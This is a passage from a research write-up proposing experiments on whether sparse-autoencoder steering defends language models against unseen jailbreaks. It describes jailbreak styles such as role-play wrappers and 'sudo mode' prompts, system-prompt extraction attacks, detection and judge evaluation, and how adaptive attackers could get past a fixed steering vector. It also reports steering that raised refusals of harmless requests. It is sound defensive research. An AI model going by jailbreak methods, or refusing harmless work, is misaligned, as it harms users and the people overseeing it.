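These experiments need SAEs trained from several seeds, because results from one dictionary may not hold for another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. CC-Delta's Llama dictionary is about that size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second SAE when the dictionaries had 512 features, but only 54.5% did when they had 32,768. Matched features can still point in different directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs features whose directions have a cosine above 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

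Comparing the finished steering vectors therefore makes more sense than comparing the lists of features. The vectors will agree to some extent across seeds anyway, since they all come from the same prompt pairs. To allow for this, researchers could remove each vector's component along the ordinary difference of means and compare what is left.

Researchers could also steer separately with features that recur across seeds and features that don't. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that recurring features carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms of text. If the unstable features provided the defense, that would count against the shared-cause explanation.

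*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) provides three designs for random dictionaries. One freezes the decoder's directions at random values, another freezes the encoder, and a third, called "soft-frozen", lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. On a test of causal editing, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

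That result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because soft-frozen dictionaries can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that point, whereas a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the target. The fully frozen decoder is the better control. With it, causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still high for random directions.

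If a baseline with meaningless features matched the trained SAEs on left-out attacks, the selected features would not need to mean anything. If principal components matched the SAEs, sparsity would be unnecessary, which would favour the selection-procedure explanation. A weaker form of the shared-cause explanation could still hold, because a good selection rule might find the same causes in another basis. If the SAEs kept a large lead even with many pairs, that would count against both the selection-procedure and noise-reduction explanations.

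### Harmless text around the same request

CC-Delta compares a request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak. The context test adds two versions of each prompt. One puts the request inside a harmless passage, such as an encyclopedia article, and the other puts it inside harmless instructions, such as formatting rules for a recipe collection. Both have as many tokens before and after the request as the jailbreak does, so the request keeps its position.

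The instructions matter because jailbreak wrappers contain many of them. If the encyclopedia passage were the only control, a feature for elaborate instructions would look specific to jailbreaks. The invented strengths below show how the extra versions separate three features that could easily be confused when using CC-Delta.

| What the feature responds to | Plain request | Harmless passage | Harmless instructions | Jailbreak |
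|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being near the start of the prompt | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Absence of elaborate instructions | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Harm | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Researchers would first check that the model still refuses the request when it appears inside the harmless text. If it doesn't, the text is acting as a jailbreak and can't serve as a control. They would then steer separately with two sets of features: context features, which shift about as much in harmless text as in jailbreaks, and features that shift mainly in jailbreaks. It would count against the shared-cause explanation if the context features alone blocked unseen attacks, or if almost no features were left after removing them.

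Chowdhury and colleagues varied the request instead of the surrounding text. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and put both in the same role-play wrapper at the same position. From the average activations they built this vector:

$$v=\big(\bar h_{\text{harmful, plain}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless, plain}}\big)-\big(\bar h_{\text{harmful, wrapped}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless, wrapped}}\big)$$

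Rearranging the terms gives the wrapper's effect on harmless requests minus its effect on harmful ones, so adding the vector reverses whatever the wrapper does only to harmful requests. Effects common to both, such as moving the request to a later position, cancel out. Adding the vector at the tokens that open the model's answer restored refusal in up to 100% of the cases where role-play had removed it. This result is exploratory because the vector was built and tested on the same requests.

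Their measurements also raise a doubt about the token positions CC-Delta uses. In the later layers of three models, when role-play succeeded, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the request's tokens but only 9–14% at the tokens that open the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, the difference kept 26–30% of its strength at those opening tokens.

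CC-Delta selects features on the request's tokens, where these wrappers weakened the harm signal least. Much of the shift it finds there could come from ordinary context, though the two studies used different layers and wrappers. The wrapped prompts for Llama and Qwen also lacked the usual system message, but Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

### How studies hold out attacks

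Researchers mean very different things by "testing on new attacks". *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) takes its test prompts from the same collection as the jailbreaks in its training dataset, so it tests generalization to new prompts more than to new attack methods. It leaves other attack families to future work.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, left out each of five jailbreak types in turn and trained a text classifier on the rest. It missed none of the prompts that told the model to act as a superior system or enter "sudo mode", both of which closely resembled prompts in the training data. It missed 8% of the ethical appeals, the most distinct type. The real gap may be larger because mislabelled examples of the left-out type probably remained in the training data. Other classifiers, with accuracy of just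 over 80%, had assigned most of the type labels.

For a related problem, attacks that extract a model's hidden system prompt, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out each of four attack families in turn and still detected 99.98% of the attacks on average. A score that high could mean that the detector is excellent or that the families share an easy signal. By contrast, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a detector adapted to known jailbreaks generalized poorly to unseen ones. Tests that leave out a family therefore vary in difficulty.

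Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, offer a way to measure how new an attack is to a model. For each known attack $k$, they calculate $p_k(x)$, roughly the share of that attack's own prompts whose activations are at least as unusual for it as those of prompt $x$. The distance from a new attack $Q$ to its nearest known relative is then, apart from a fixed threshold that they subtract,

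$$D(Q)=\min_k\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[-\log p_k(x)\big]$$

If $Q$ were the same as a known attack, $D$ would be about 1. In 330 runs over eleven attack methods and four models, each run left out one attack and tested for streams of prompts that no known attack could explain. The two main detectors flagged 46% and 65% of the streams that switched to a left-out attack, and the rest did not look new enough to trigger an alarm.

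Across the eleven methods, distance had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate. A high correlation is expected, because the detectors use nearly the same quantity to decide whether to raise an alarm. Distance is still a useful scale for steering experiments. Under the similar-attacks explanation, sparse and dense steering should both do well on nearby attacks and fail on distant ones. An advantage for sparse steering that grew with distance would instead support the shared-cause explanation. Researchers should also measure distance in the text, since attacks that share an internal cause may have similar activations despite looking unrelated.

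A strict design would use different jailbreak families and different harmful requests to build the vector, tune it and test it. With eight families, researchers could build the vector from six, choose the strength and number of features on a seventh, and test once on the eighth, then repeat with the families in different roles.

The choice of judge also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. On a set of answers without outright refusals, more than a third of the answers that one judge counted as successful jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels. StrongReject, which Assogba and colleagues used, came second on both datasets but still disagreed with the human labels on 7–10% of answers, while CC-Delta's lead over the better dense method was under three points on most models. Such errors matter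 more if they affect the two methods unequally, which could happen because steering can produce odd, half-coherent answers, so people should label a sample from each method.

### Shared and attack-specific features

To test invariance, researchers would run the feature selection separately in each training family. A feature would count as shared if it passed in, say, at least five of six families, and as attack-specific if it passed in only one. The researchers would then build one vector from the shared features and another from the attack-specific ones, with the same number of features and the same length, and test both on the left-out family.

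CC-Delta can't rotate through all the families in its current form, because it requires the request to appear word for word. For jailbreaks that reword the request, researchers could read the activations at the chat-format tokens after the prompt, which every prompt has. Looser matching may also work, since Kumar and Ahuja found that pairing instruction tokens at random worked about as well on Llama as their usual scheme, perhaps because many of a request's tokens carry similar safety information.

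A large shared set would not prove much by itself. Chance couldn't explain it, because if 500 of the 131,072 features were picked at random for each of six jailbreak families, hardly any would be picked for five of them. But added text could, because every wrapper adds text, and features that respond to added text would be selected in all six families. The shared set should therefore exclude features that also shift in harmless text.

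The average shifts in the two sets must also be estimated with equal precision. With 250 pairs per family, a shared feature's average shift is estimated from at least 1,250 pairs, and an attack-specific feature's from only 250. Researchers can correct for this by using 250 pairs for every feature, drawn from several families for the shared ones. If the shared set then does no better than the attack-specific set on left-out families, the central prediction of the shared-cause explanation fails.

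Varying the number of attack families and the number of pairs separately would distinguish random noise from signals peculiar to particular attacks. One set of runs would spread 1,600 pairs over two, four or six families. Another would keep four families and use 400, 1,600 or 6,400 pairs. Each pair should have its own harmful request, because otherwise adding families would also change the number of different requests used to compute the vector. The runs should also use several random choices of families, in case one unusually informative family accounts for the results.

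If sparse steering generalizes better because it reduces noise, its lead over dense steering should depend on the number of training pairs rather than the number of jailbreak families. Dense steering should then close most of the gap at 6,400 pairs. If sparse steering kept its lead there, random noise in the dense vector would be a poor explanation for that lead.

### Restoring features under an unseen jailbreak

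Steering can stop an attack that never touched the steered features, simply by pushing hard enough towards refusal. Restoring the features avoids this. For an unseen jailbreak, researchers set each selected feature back to its strength on the plain version of the same request:

$$h\leftarrow h+\sum_{i\in S}\big(z_i^{\text{plain}}-z_i^{\text{jailbreak}}\big)\,d_i$$

If the jailbreak left these features alone, the sum is zero and nothing happens. CC-Delta would still add its full vector.

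Let $R(a,b)$ be the refusal rate when the prompt is $a$ and the selected features have the values they take under prompt $b$. The total effect of the jailbreak then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R(\text{plain},\text{plain})-R(\text{jail},\text{jail})}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{R(\text{jail},\text{plain})-R(\text{jail},\text{jail})}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{R(\text{plain},\text{plain})-R(\text{jail},\text{plain})}_{\text{direct}}$$

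The indirect effect is the part of a jailbreak's effect that passes through the selected features, and the direct effect is the rest. Suppose a model refuses 95% of plain requests and 20% of jailbroken ones, and restoring the features raises refusal of the jailbroken requests to 65%. The jailbreak then lowered refusal by 75 points, 45 through the features and 30 through everything else.

The reverse test sets the features to their jailbroken values while the model processes a plain request. The effect can be much smaller than in the original test if other parts of the model also support refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues found this difference with three attention heads in Llama. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the role-play scenario reduced harmful answers by 56 points, but inserting the scenario's outputs into a prompt without the scenario added only 20. Replacing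 the outputs of random groups of heads did not reproduce the reduction.

These experiments need more than one random control. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied a small Qwen model under attack. At the position where the answer begins, replacing the whole activation with an average from harmful requests restored refusal every time. An average from harmless requests did the same, so the replacement was merely disrupting the attack. Adding only a harm direction restored refusal 48% of the time, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same length. Individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%.

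The experiment should use dozens of control sets, whose features match the selected ones in how often they are active and how far they shift. Another control would use feature values from a plain harmless request. If those values restore as much refusal, the result has nothing to do with harm.

Kumar and Ahuja's LOCA is close to this experiment, but it chooses new features for every jailbreak. The mediation test would fix them in advance, using other attack families. It should also grade complete answers, because in 10% of Kumar and Ahuja's Llama examples, the answers to the plain request and its jailbroken version began with the same word, so a first-token measure could not distinguish them.

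A high indirect effect would not show how the features influence refusal. To test whether they act through the refusal direction, researchers could restore the features while holding the activation along that direction at its jailbroken value. If refusal no longer returned, the features would probably be acting through that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues ran a similar test on an early component and some later attention heads, both of which they had found to be influential. Holding the heads at their original outputs left the component's effect unchanged, so the test did not show that the component works through the heads.

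The shared-cause explanation predicts a large indirect effect across several left-out jailbreak families. This explanation would be hard to defend if the selected features restored no more refusal than random features did, even if steering with the selected features blocked the same attacks.

### Harmless role-play and persuasion

Broad suppression is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers would put harmless requests into the personas, developer modes and persuasive styles that jailbreaks use, then count the refusals the intervention adds and check whether the answers still follow the instructions. Ordinary benchmark questions are a poor substitute because few resemble a jailbreak.

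In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, steering against the role-play scenario made models refuse more harmful requests, but it also raised refusals of the matched harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In Gemma, refusals rose more for harmless requests than for harmful ones. Testing only jailbreaks would have made the steering look like a strong defence.

The fairest comparison allows every method the same number of new refusals of harmless prompts, for example two in a hundred, and then measures safety separately for each attack family. *Beyond AUROC* evaluates jailbreak detectors similarly, at fixed low false-positive rates. It also checks whether a threshold set on carefully chosen harmless prompts still works on prompts like those of real users. The same check would be sensible for steering strength.

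Jailbreaks could share a cause even if steering makes the model refuse more harmless requests, since that cause could be the model's willingness to follow elaborate instructions. But if sparse steering lost its advantage when methods were compared at equal rates of refusing harmless requests, its transfer to unseen jailbreaks would need no special explanation.

### An invented set of results

All the numbers in this table are invented. Safety is the average over eight left-out families, out of 100.

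| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Safety with no defence | 50 |
| Unselected dense vector | 65 |
| Selection rule in a frozen random dictionary | 68 |
| Selection rule in principal components | 74 |
| Selection rule in trained SAEs | 78 |
| Four times as many pairs | Dense 67, SAE 78 |
| Six families instead of two, same number of pairs | SAE rises from 70 to 78 |
| Selected features that shift equally in harmless text | 60% of them; steering with the others gives 77 |
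| Shared and attack-specific features | 77 and 69 |
| Lost refusal that returns when features are restored | 45%, against 12% for random features |
| New refusals after SAE steering | 30 points on jailbreaks, 4 on harmless role-play |

SAE steering raises safety by 28 points. An ordinary dense vector raises it by 15, so similarity between attacks could account for up to about half of the improvement. Selecting principal components adds 9 points and using an SAE instead adds the last 4, so the selection procedure explains most of the 13-point gap between sparse and dense steering. Noise explains little of the gap, because quadrupling the pairs only narrows it to 11 points.

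The results also fit the shared-cause explanation fairly well. Shared features transfer better, using more attack families helps, and restoring the selected features brings back far more refusal than restoring random ones. But more than half of the lost refusal doesn't return, so these attacks also work in other ways. Most of the selected features seem to represent context and contribute almost nothing.

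The last 4 points might be due to chance. If the difference between SAEs and principal components had a standard deviation of 8 points across the eight families, its standard error would be 2.8 points. Testing thousands more prompts from the same families would barely reduce this error.

If refusals of harmless role-play had risen by 28 points instead of 4, broad suppression would explain most of the safety gain, and researchers would have to repeat the other comparisons with a weaker intervention.

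### Attackers who adapt

Even a perfect score on left-out families would be weak evidence of safety against an attacker who knows the defence. A fixed test set contains attacks written before the defence existed, so the result is an average over prompts that nobody designed to beat it. An attacker cares about the best prompt they can find. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, a test set would show 99% safety, yet someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their odds. Defences have generally looked considerably weaker against attackers who could adapt to them than on fixed test sets.

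CC-Delta adds the same vector to every prompt, so an attacker has a fixed target. The attacker could search for prompts that push the model further in the opposite direction, or that get an answer without using the steered features.

The shared-cause explanation concerns what existing attacks have in common, so it could still be true if such an attacker succeeded. Running the mediation test on the new prompts would show how the attack had worked. If restoring the selected features brought refusal back, the attack would have exploited the same weakness more strongly, and a stronger or more flexible intervention might stop it. If refusal stayed low, the attacker would have found a cause that the training families didn't reveal.
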